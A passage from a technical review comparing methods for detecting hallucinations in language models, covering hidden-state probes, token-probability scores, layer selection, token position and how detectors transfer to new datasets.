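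The HaluBench result also needs caution. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat the benchmark as free of the wording problem, and TxtEmb scores about 0.50 in one of their figures. But it scores 0.77 in their results table, the value in the table above, and they use a similar value to calculate DRIFT's lead. If 0.77 is right, wording alone predicts many of the labels, and the log-probability classifier does no better than the control. Another of their methods, which they say requires the answer in the prompt, scored 0.97 on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA led the control by only 0.06 and DRIFT by 0.04, below the researchers' own threshold.

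On RAGTruth, neither probe beat chance. The paper states that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but its results table lists 0.78 for a classifier that measures how hidden states vary across ten sampled responses, and 0.39 for PRISM. The benchmark may therefore be easier than the paper suggests. In Agnimo and colleagues' tests of Mistral 7B, MSP had an AUROC of 0.76 on RAGTruth.

Those tests used responses that Mistral had generated. RAGTruth's human labels cover a fixed set of responses from six earlier models, so Llama-3.3-70B was apparently processing other models' text, although the paper describes the test as free generation. If so, Llama's token probabilities measured how predictable another model's response was under Llama.

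These results do not support the paper's claim that detection must use internal representations because probabilities fail. TruthfulQA is an especially hard test for probabilities because its questions invite popular misconceptions, and a model may give those misconceptions high probability. On HaluBench, the paper's classifier scored 0.76 using log-probabilities, compared with 0.50 for the hidden-state score INSIDE. After the initial pass through the model, the classifier took about 2 milliseconds per answer, compared with 111 for SAPLMA and 1,191 for DRIFT.

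SAPLMA's success carried over to other models, with an average AUROC across all 12 of 0.71 on TruthfulQA and 0.88 on HaluBench. But the researchers ran the log-probability classifier only on Llama-3.3-70B, so the comparison between hidden states and trained probability features covers one model.

### Probes on Qwen3

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) trained probes on the models' own answers rather than on supplied ones. It used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters and three datasets: TriviaQA, GSM8K (maths problems) and MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions). It labelled the answers by automatically matching them against the expected ones.

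The PEP method inserts a few trainable vectors into the sequence of input embeddings, usually at the beginning. The frozen model processes these vectors with the question and answer, and a linear probe takes one of the resulting hidden states as input. Training adjusts the inserted vectors and the probe together. Unlike an ordinary probe, PEP therefore changes what the hidden states contain.

PEP, the more flexible method, did better than an ordinary linear probe in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.856 for PEP and 0.762 for the linear probe. The exception was the smallest model on MedQA, where both methods were close to chance. PEP also took much longer to train, about 85 minutes on one graphics processor for the TriviaQA result and 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K.

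Some of this gain may reflect a weak baseline. The linear probes used a fixed penalty of $C = 1$, while Lee and colleagues got better results with 0.001. The ordinary probe also did worse with larger models on two datasets. On GSM8K, its AUROC fell from 0.821 with the 0.6B model to 0.704 with the 32B model. Overfitting could cause this decline, because larger models have longer hidden states, but the larger models' errors may also be harder to detect.

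This study also included average log-probability as a baseline, but its paired tests compare only PEP and the linear probe, so they do not show that an ordinary probe beats token probabilities. In other studies, the advantage has varied greatly between models. In Dakhmouche and colleagues' MMLU tests, for example, hidden states helped far more with Qwen3-8B than with Llama-3.1-8B.

Two further experiments suggest that such probes detect more than the model's uncertainty about its particular answer. PEP applied before the model had written anything outperformed the ordinary linear probe applied afterwards in eight of nine combinations. There was no answer yet when PEP was applied, so much of its signal must have come from the question.

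The researchers also used detectors built on one model to judge TriviaQA answers from another. For a given set of answers, the best detector was typically the one built on Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, even when another model wrote the answers. This may be because the larger model can answer more of the questions correctly. A fair comparison would therefore test such a detector against the larger model's own probability for the answer, as well as the probability from the model that wrote it.

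### What happens on new datasets

To test transfer, Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two datasets and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with the earlier results for Qwen3-8B, where training and test questions came from the same dataset.

| Test dataset | Linear probe, same dataset (Qwen3-8B) | PEP, same dataset (Qwen3-8B) | Linear probe, new dataset (Gemma 3 12B) | PEP, new dataset (Gemma 3 12B) |
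|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| GSM8K | 0.776 | 0.839 | 0.568 | 0.516 |
| MedQA | 0.700 | 0.734 | 0.512 | 0.527 |

The linear probe scored only 0.51 to 0.57 on new datasets. The table doesn't show the exact size of the drop because the model also changed, but all three results are close to chance. This was a severe test. The answer is a short phrase, a worked solution or a single letter, depending on the dataset, so a probe that reads a token near the end of the answer gets quite different input in each case.

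DRIFT transferred just as poorly. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on each of their six benchmarks and tested it on the other five. Only two of the 30 results exceeded 0.60, and the best was 0.725, for a probe trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307 on HaluBench, so it usually ranked correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

Trained detectors that use only token probabilities also transfer poorly. LOS-Net could still detect some errors on a new dataset or model, but it did not beat the simple probability scores. Poor transfer therefore seems to be a general result of learning from one dataset's labels, whether the input is hidden states or probabilities. Vazhentsev and colleagues' regression on token distances also performed worse than MSP on three of five new datasets.

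A little new training can restore the advantage. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LOS-Net for ten more passes over labelled examples from the new setting, which took less than a minute. It then beat the best untrained score in 15 of 18 transfers between datasets and 15 of 18 between models. It also beat a LOS-Net trained from scratch for the same ten passes in 16 of 18 transfers of each kind, so the original training still helped.

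### Results by method family

The table lists these results with those from earlier sections. The figures come from different models and datasets, so small differences between rows mean little. "Graded answers" are answers marked right or wrong.

| Method family | Labels needed | Extra cost per answer | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | Almost none | AUROC 0.56 to 0.71 on the four tasks of Agnimo and colleagues | Nothing to retrain, but results vary by task |
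| Bayesian last layer | Labelled task examples | Small calculation after a one-off fit | Often better calibration, with little evidence on error ranking | Few tests on language models |
| Distance from reference texts | Reference texts, but no grades | Small calculation | AUROC 0.27 to 0.50 on the same four tasks | Often detects a new domain, but is a poor guide to errors |
| Token distances with a regression | Graded answers | About 8% of generation time | Beats MSP mainly where MSP is weak | Below MSP on three of five datasets |
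| EigenScore | None | Ten sampled answers | AUROC 0.44 to 0.61 on the same four tasks | Nothing to retrain, but results vary by task |
| Linear probe on hidden states | Graded answers | Very small | AUROC 0.70 to 0.78 with Qwen3-8B | AUROC 0.51 to 0.57 with Gemma 3 12B |
| Trained detector on token probabilities (LOS-Net) | Graded answers | Very small | AUROC 0.72 to 0.95 | Below simple probability scores until it gets further training |

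## Do middle layers carry a better uncertainty signal than the last layer?

For probes trained to detect hallucinations, some layer before the last usually gives a better signal. In two studies that report exact figures for both layers, the earlier layer's AUROC is about 0.04 to 0.08 higher. The best layer is often well past the midpoint, though, and it varies with the model, the task and the token whose vector the probe uses. The choice of token can matter more than the layer.

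### Early evidence

*Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) examined only the last layer, because only its final hidden state directly influences the response. That is a good reason to focus on the last layer when studying how a model produces its output, but a detector can use a vector from any layer if it differs between right and wrong answers.

Azaria and Mitchell compared several layers in 2023, when they introduced SAPLMA. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they gave true and false statements to OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, which both have 32 layers. They trained a separate network on each of layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32, using statements on five topics, and tested it on a sixth. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that certain intermediate layers did best. But the models read the statements rather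 than generating them, so the experiment doesn't show that these layers reveal a model's own errors. It also didn't test any layer before the 16th.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B write their own answers across ten datasets. They trained linear probes on the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model, and probes on middle to later layers often worked best.

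The pattern may extend beyond hallucinations. Wang and colleagues cite *Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) as evidence that intermediate layers encode rich information across many architectures and domains. Researchers still use different layers, however. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) describes final hidden states as a common choice for SAPLMA, and adds versions that use a middle layer and an upper-middle layer.

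### A probe at every layer

Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network on the last generated token's hidden state at every layer. They used five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets, with Mistral 7B Instruct and several Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models' answers counted as correct if they exactly matched the reference, and a language model judged the rest. A separate model, TrueTeacher, graded the summaries.

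The best layer was always an intermediate one, but its position varied considerably between models and datasets. The paper shows the last layer's AUROC only in graphs, but its tables give a rough idea of the gap between late and intermediate layers. One selection rule often picked very late layers on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral, the layers it picked had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.10 lower than the layers picked by the researchers' own rule.

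In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) tested every layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the model's own answers. For each entry of the hidden state, they took the largest value over the answer's tokens. They then reduced the resulting vector to 64 numbers and trained a logistic probe on them.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) averages the hidden states over tokens instead. The probed models processed RAGTruth responses that other models had written, so the probes don't detect the probed models' own errors. The table gives AUROC.

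| Model and dataset | Last layer | Best layer tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA | 0.833 | 0.882 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.834 | 0.875 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RAGTruth | 0.668 | 0.733 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAGTruth | 0.700 | 0.778 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RAGTruth | 0.736 | 0.803 | 0.067 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RAGTruth | 0.732 | 0.785 | 0.053 |

On TruthfulQA, uncertainty estimates from the token embeddings that enter the first block had an AUROC of 0.823, almost as high as the last layer's 0.834. These embeddings contain only the identity of each token, so the wording of the answers may provide much of the signal on this dataset. On TyDiQA, the embeddings reached only 0.765, so the model's processing added more there.

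The RAGTruth figures come from cross-validation on 5,000 responses. When trained on all 15,090 training responses, the middle-layer probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on the test set, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes were near chance on the same benchmark. Part of the high score comes from differences in error rates between the six models that wrote the responses. When AUROC was computed for each model separately and then averaged, the best probe scored 0.857 instead of 0.894. Comparing only responses of similar length lowered its AUROC to 0.881, so length explains little of the score.

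### How picking the best layer exaggerates the gap

When every layer is tested and the best one is chosen, its measured score tends to be too high. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.80, and a small test set measures each with a standard error of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the highest measured AUROC would average about 0.86, so the best layer would appear to beat the last by about 0.06. In practice, all layers are tested on the same answers, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the apparent advantage would average about 0.02.

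*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* may overstate the AUROC of its best layers because it appears to choose them by their test AUROC. Each test set has about 80 answers, so an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. The paper estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02, but choosing the best layer on the test set could produce a difference of that size by itself.

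Other studies choose the layer in different ways. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests six layers and reports the best one for each combination of model and probe. It chooses that layer using the original statements and keeps it for the reworded versions, so selection bias mainly affects the results on the original statements. *LUMOS* (2026) avoids this bias by choosing the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate development set.

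Choosing the best-scoring layer can't explain most of the gaps in the table. The RAGTruth comparison used 5,000 responses and only seven layers per model, so the sampling error is small. For Qwen2.5-7B on the other two datasets, AUROC rises and falls fairly smoothly with depth. Averaged over blocks 15 to 23, a range Sharma and colleagues based on earlier research, AUROC is still 0.035 higher than at the last layer on TyDiQA and 0.033 higher on TruthfulQA. Using the best layer instead of this average adds only about 0.01.

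One run per layer may not reliably identify the best layer, even with a large test set. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1 8B on PsiLoQA, logistic probes at three consecutive layers had AUROCs of 0.885, 0.792 and 0.856. The dip probably comes from how the probes were fitted, because consecutive layers usually have similar hidden states and the test set was large (8,103 answers).

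### Is the best layer really in the middle?

The best layer is often outside the middle of the network, defined here as 25% to 75% of its depth. On three natural-language benchmarks, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* found the best probes at blocks 13 to 18 of 32 (41% to 56% of depth) for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and at blocks 19 to 25 of 28 (68% to 89%) for Qwen2.5-7B. On a fourth, synthetic dataset, Llama's last block nominally gave the best linear probe, but probes on several late blocks were almost perfect.

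The probes' AUROCs of 0.90 to nearly 1.00 on the natural-language benchmarks are weak evidence of how well they would work in ordinary use, because the benchmarks supplied the answers rather than having the model generate them. This design also put EigenScore near chance, at 0.43 to 0.53, because EigenScore samples new answers from the prompt alone and gets no information about which supplied answer it should judge.

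In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes on 500 TriviaQA questions. They measured the best depth at the last prompt token. The probe AUROC in the table is the highest across the last prompt token and the first few answer tokens. Confidence is the length-normalised probability of the answer.

| Model | Parameters | Best depth | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
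|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 9% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 45% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 47% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 59% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 25% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 85% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that the best depth varies systematically with size and architecture, but size alone predicts it poorly. In the Pythia family, the best depths are 45%, 0%, 47% and 25%, in order of increasing model size. They suspect that the 0% result, the embedding layer, may be due to an error in extracting the vectors. An error seems likely if every prompt ended with the same token, because that token's embedding would be identical for every question.

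In the five largest models, even the best layer did worse than token-probability confidence. The gap for Pythia-6.9B is 0.157 in the paper's abstract but 0.101 in its results table. A layer that does better than the last layer may therefore still do worse than the token probabilities.

The best depth also seems to depend on which tokens the probe uses. Four studies tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

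| Task | Vector | Best depth |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported text in RAGTruth | Average over response tokens | About 57% |
| Wrong answers in TyDiQA and TruthfulQA | Largest values over answer tokens | 64% |
| False supplied answers and claims | Last answer token | 68% to 89% |
| Wrong answers in TriviaQA | Last prompt token | 85% |

The tasks also differ, so we can't tell from the table whether the choice of token causes the shift. But no single depth is best, even for one model. The best depth also varies across other studies. Lee and colleagues always found the best layers in the middle, while Mrykhin and Malykh's probes applied after the answer typically did best 7 to 11 layers from the end.

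### Choosing a layer by intrinsic dimension

Wang and colleagues propose using intrinsic dimension to choose the layer, which avoids training a probe at each one. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a vector within a set of vectors. Points along a curve have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if each point is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

To estimate it, they use TwoNN, which needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points are locally spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, then

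$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}.$$

In two dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest for a quarter of the points. In ten dimensions, this is true for only about one point in a thousand. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

Across the layers of a language model, intrinsic dimension typically peaks in the intermediate layers and again, often higher, near the output. The researchers' rule, called the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension (FEPoID), aims for the earlier peak but ignores small bumps on the way up:

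1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at every layer from the hidden states of many answers.
2. Go through the local peaks from the first layer to the last.
3. Skip a peak if the dimension rises at every step from the next layer to the $w$-th layer after the peak and ends above the peak.
4. Choose the first peak that remains, or the earliest peak if none does.

Suppose nine layers have dimensions of 5, 8, 7, 9, 11, 10, 9, 14 and 16, and $w$ is 3. The three values after the peak of 8 are 7, 9 and 11, which rise at every step, so the rule skips that peak. The three values after the peak of 11 are 10, 9 and 14, which don't, so the rule chooses layer 5. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension would give the last layer.

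The table compares three rules for choosing layers, using the average AUROC of probes at the chosen layers. Validation loss is the probe's loss on 800 to 1,000 held-out answers.

| Selection rule | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, questions | Mistral 7B Instruct, questions | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
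| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

On questions, choosing the layer by FEPoID was barely better than choosing it by validation loss, and with the 1-billion-parameter Llama it was slightly worse (0.706 against 0.711). FEPoID had a clearer advantage on summaries, especially with Mistral. However, a probe can rank answers well and still have a high loss because its probabilities are too extreme, so validation AUROC would be a more direct way to choose the layer. The comparison did not include that rule.

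FEPoID needs no labels, but the final probe needs them anyway. FEPoID also saves little time, taking 10 seconds compared with about 30 seconds for training probes at all 32 layers and computing their validation losses.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, use Bayesian optimisation to choose which layer to probe. They train probes at a few layers, fit a Gaussian process to the results and use it to pick the next layer to try. This makes sense when each trial takes a lot of compute, but a 7-billion-parameter model may have only 28 layers to try. Their default layer is at 95% of the model's depth, close to the last layer.

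### Why would the last layer do worse?

One explanation is that the last layer specialises in predicting the next token. After "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the next token is probably a full stop or an end marker, as it would be after "Canberra". Next-token training therefore does little to keep the difference between a right and a wrong city easy to extract from the final state.

The difference between right and wrong answers can become harder to detect in later layers without disappearing. Suppose an average difference of 1 separates them along some direction, with noise of variance 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. If later layers add information about the next token along the same direction, with a variance of 9, the AUROC falls to 0.59. A probe can subtract the added information if other directions contain it too, but it needs enough labelled answers to learn how.

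If this explanation is right, late layers should do better at the last prompt token, where the next token begins the answer. Ji and colleagues found that deeper layers worked best at that position. Roy and colleagues found the same with Qwen2.5-7B but the opposite with Pythia-6.9B.

An image experiment by Wang and colleagues also supports the explanation. They trained small networks to classify CIFAR-10 images using the layers of a vision transformer that had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose with depth and was highest at the final block. We would expect that block's specialisation to help here, because its original task was also to recognise what an image shows. However, recognising an object is a different task from predicting the model's own mistakes.

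Wang and colleagues offer a related explanation based on intrinsic dimension. They suggest that its first peak reflects abstract meaning and the later one surface details that return as the model gets closer to choosing a token. Their rule's success is indirect evidence for this. But in the vision transformer, intrinsic dimension and accuracy both rose towards the end, so a late rise in dimension doesn't always make the last layers worse.

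A further test gives little support to the idea that FEPoID finds the layer with the most abstract meaning. The researchers trained probes to identify the topic of news articles at the chosen layer and the three layers on each side. All seven probes scored between 0.983 and 0.984.

Most of the decline in Sharma and colleagues' results occurs before the final normalisation, so the loss of the hidden state's length in that step can't have caused it. On TyDiQA, AUROC falls from 0.882 at block 17 (counting from zero) to 0.840 at block 23 and 0.831 at block 24, then stays at about that level until the final block. Comparing the final state before and after normalisation would directly test whether losing the length also weakens the signal.

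Some of the gap may come from how the probes were trained, since Lee and colleagues' last-layer probe improved with a stronger regularisation penalty. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a similar problem at intermediate layers, where probes on the full hidden state nearly memorised their training data. Tuning the penalty raised their test AUROC from 0.786–0.851 to 0.886–0.900. If the last layer needs a stronger penalty than a middle layer, using the same penalty for both would exaggerate the gap.

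### Which token should the probe use?

Orgad and colleagues found that the signal was strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the tokens containing the exact answer. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", those are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives AUROC for the instruction-tuned models. The probe's layer was chosen for each position using validation data. The lowest logit is a simple confidence score that needs no training.

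| Score and position | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit, whole response | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

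Using the exact answer instead of the last token raised the probe's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.18. The simple logit score improved by similar amounts, so the probe's lead over it changed little. A study that applies its probe to the exact answer but averages probabilities over the whole response would therefore give the probe an unfair advantage. Finding the exact answer also takes an extra step, which Orgad and colleagues did by prompting an instruction-tuned model.

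The last generated token is particularly unreliable when a model keeps writing after it has answered. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often continued until it reached the length limit. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, it began with "No" but eventually concluded that the answer was yes. In other cases it repeated itself or drifted to another subject.

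They cut the response after its first sentence and use that sentence's last token. With FEPoID selecting the layer, this raised Llama's average AUROC on the question-answering datasets from 0.725 to 0.875. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence anyway, and its AUROC rose only from 0.853 to 0.869. Llama's gain is larger than any gap between layers in the earlier table.

Cutting the response also helped other methods. Predictive entropy, which uses the probabilities of several sampled answers, improved from 0.582 to 0.764 with Llama. The method suits short answers best, because a vector from the first sentence can't reflect an error in the third.

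For long responses, averaging over all tokens may be better than using a single token. On RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80 with averages and 0.63 to 0.70 with the second-to-last token. An unsupported claim can appear anywhere in these responses, so a single position may miss it. The last prompt token gave an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. This is compatible with Orgad and colleagues' strong result at the end of the question, because their models were about to write the answers themselves, whereas Rathmayr and colleagues' models had not yet processed the response the probe was supposed to judge.

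### Does combining layers help?

Combining layers could remove the need to choose one. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which an ensemble of probes from all layers did best. But the gains in direct comparisons are mostly small. Roy and colleagues found that concatenating layers raised AUROC by only 0.3% to 0.8%, and averaging them lowered it by 1.2% to 2.1%.

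Sharma and colleagues designed a more compact combination called LOTUS. It has three steps:

1. At each of nine consecutive blocks, summarise every entry of the hidden state over the answer's tokens. One summary contains the largest values, another the 5th and 95th percentiles, and a third the same percentiles of the change between blocks.
2. Arrange each summary as a matrix $X$, with rows for blocks and columns for hidden-state entries or their percentiles, and compress it to $G = U_L^\top X U_F$. For the first two summaries, $U_L$ combines the nine rows into five and $U_F$ combines the columns into 64. The third becomes a 4-by-64 matrix.
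3. Join the compressed summaries into 896 numbers and train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on graded answers.

Compressing the rows and columns separately requires far fewer numbers than a general linear map. For Llama 3.1 8B's largest-value summary, $U_L$ and $U_F$ contain about 262,000 numbers, while a general map to the same 320 outputs would need 11.8 million. The researchers fit both matrices without labels by keeping the directions in which the summaries are largest.

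The table compares LOTUS with two simpler inputs of the same size, using the same classifier. All figures are AUROC.

| Input | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA | Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B, TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS, nine layers | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.825 |
| Best single layer | 0.881 | 0.865 | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Average of the nine layers | 0.879 | 0.870 | 0.883 | 0.809 |

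LOTUS clearly beat the best single layer in only one of the four cases. Its performance still depends on which nine blocks it uses. The researchers fixed blocks 15 to 23 for both models, but Llama did better with blocks 7 to 15, scoring 0.912 on TruthfulQA and 0.856 on TyDiQA. With Llama's last nine blocks, the scores were 0.878 and 0.795, so the decline in late layers also appears when blocks are combined.

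LOTUS also outperformed HARP, which uses only weak directions of the last layer, by 0.02 to 0.12 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The two methods also use different summaries and classifiers, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole gap.

The same experiments reveal a larger problem with HARP's evaluation, which is that its released code puts some answers to a question in the training set and others in the test set. With ten answers per question and a 75:25 split, about 94% of eligible questions end up in both. When Sharma and colleagues kept all answers to a question in the same set, HARP's AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.13 and LOTUS's by 0.02 to 0.12. The way a study splits its data can therefore affect AUROC more than its choice of layer.

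In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) train a small network on one number from every layer instead of whole hidden states. At each layer, they measure how much a token's hidden state moves towards the state of each token in its context, and compare this with how much the token attends to each one. A large mismatch suggests that the feed-forward sublayer, rather than attention, produced most of the change. They average the mismatch over the response's tokens to get the layer's number.

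On HaluEval with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best single layer's mismatch had an AUROC of 0.769, and the combination of all layers reached 0.800. Across three models and four datasets, the combined probe beat SAPLMA in every comparison except Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on TriviaQA (10 of 12). Combining layers may help more here because each layer contributes only one number, whereas a single hidden state contains thousands.

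### When to use the last layer

A Bayesian last layer needs the vector that the output weights multiply, which leaves little choice of layer. The last layer is also a reasonable choice for a model fine-tuned as a classifier, because training has adapted its final features to the labels. Vazhentsev and colleagues' distances, when computed from representations averaged over the answer, also usually worked best at the last layer.

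For a hallucination probe, it makes more sense to compare several layers, including the last, than to use the last by default. The model computes every layer's hidden state in the same pass, so the comparison only requires training a few more small probes. Researchers should tune each probe's regularization penalty separately, keep all answers to a question in the same data split, and choose the layer on validation questions before using the test set. If they have too few labelled answers to compare layers reliably, a layer about 60% of the way through the model is probably a better default than the last, at least for the 3- to 14-billion-parameter models that most of these studies tested.
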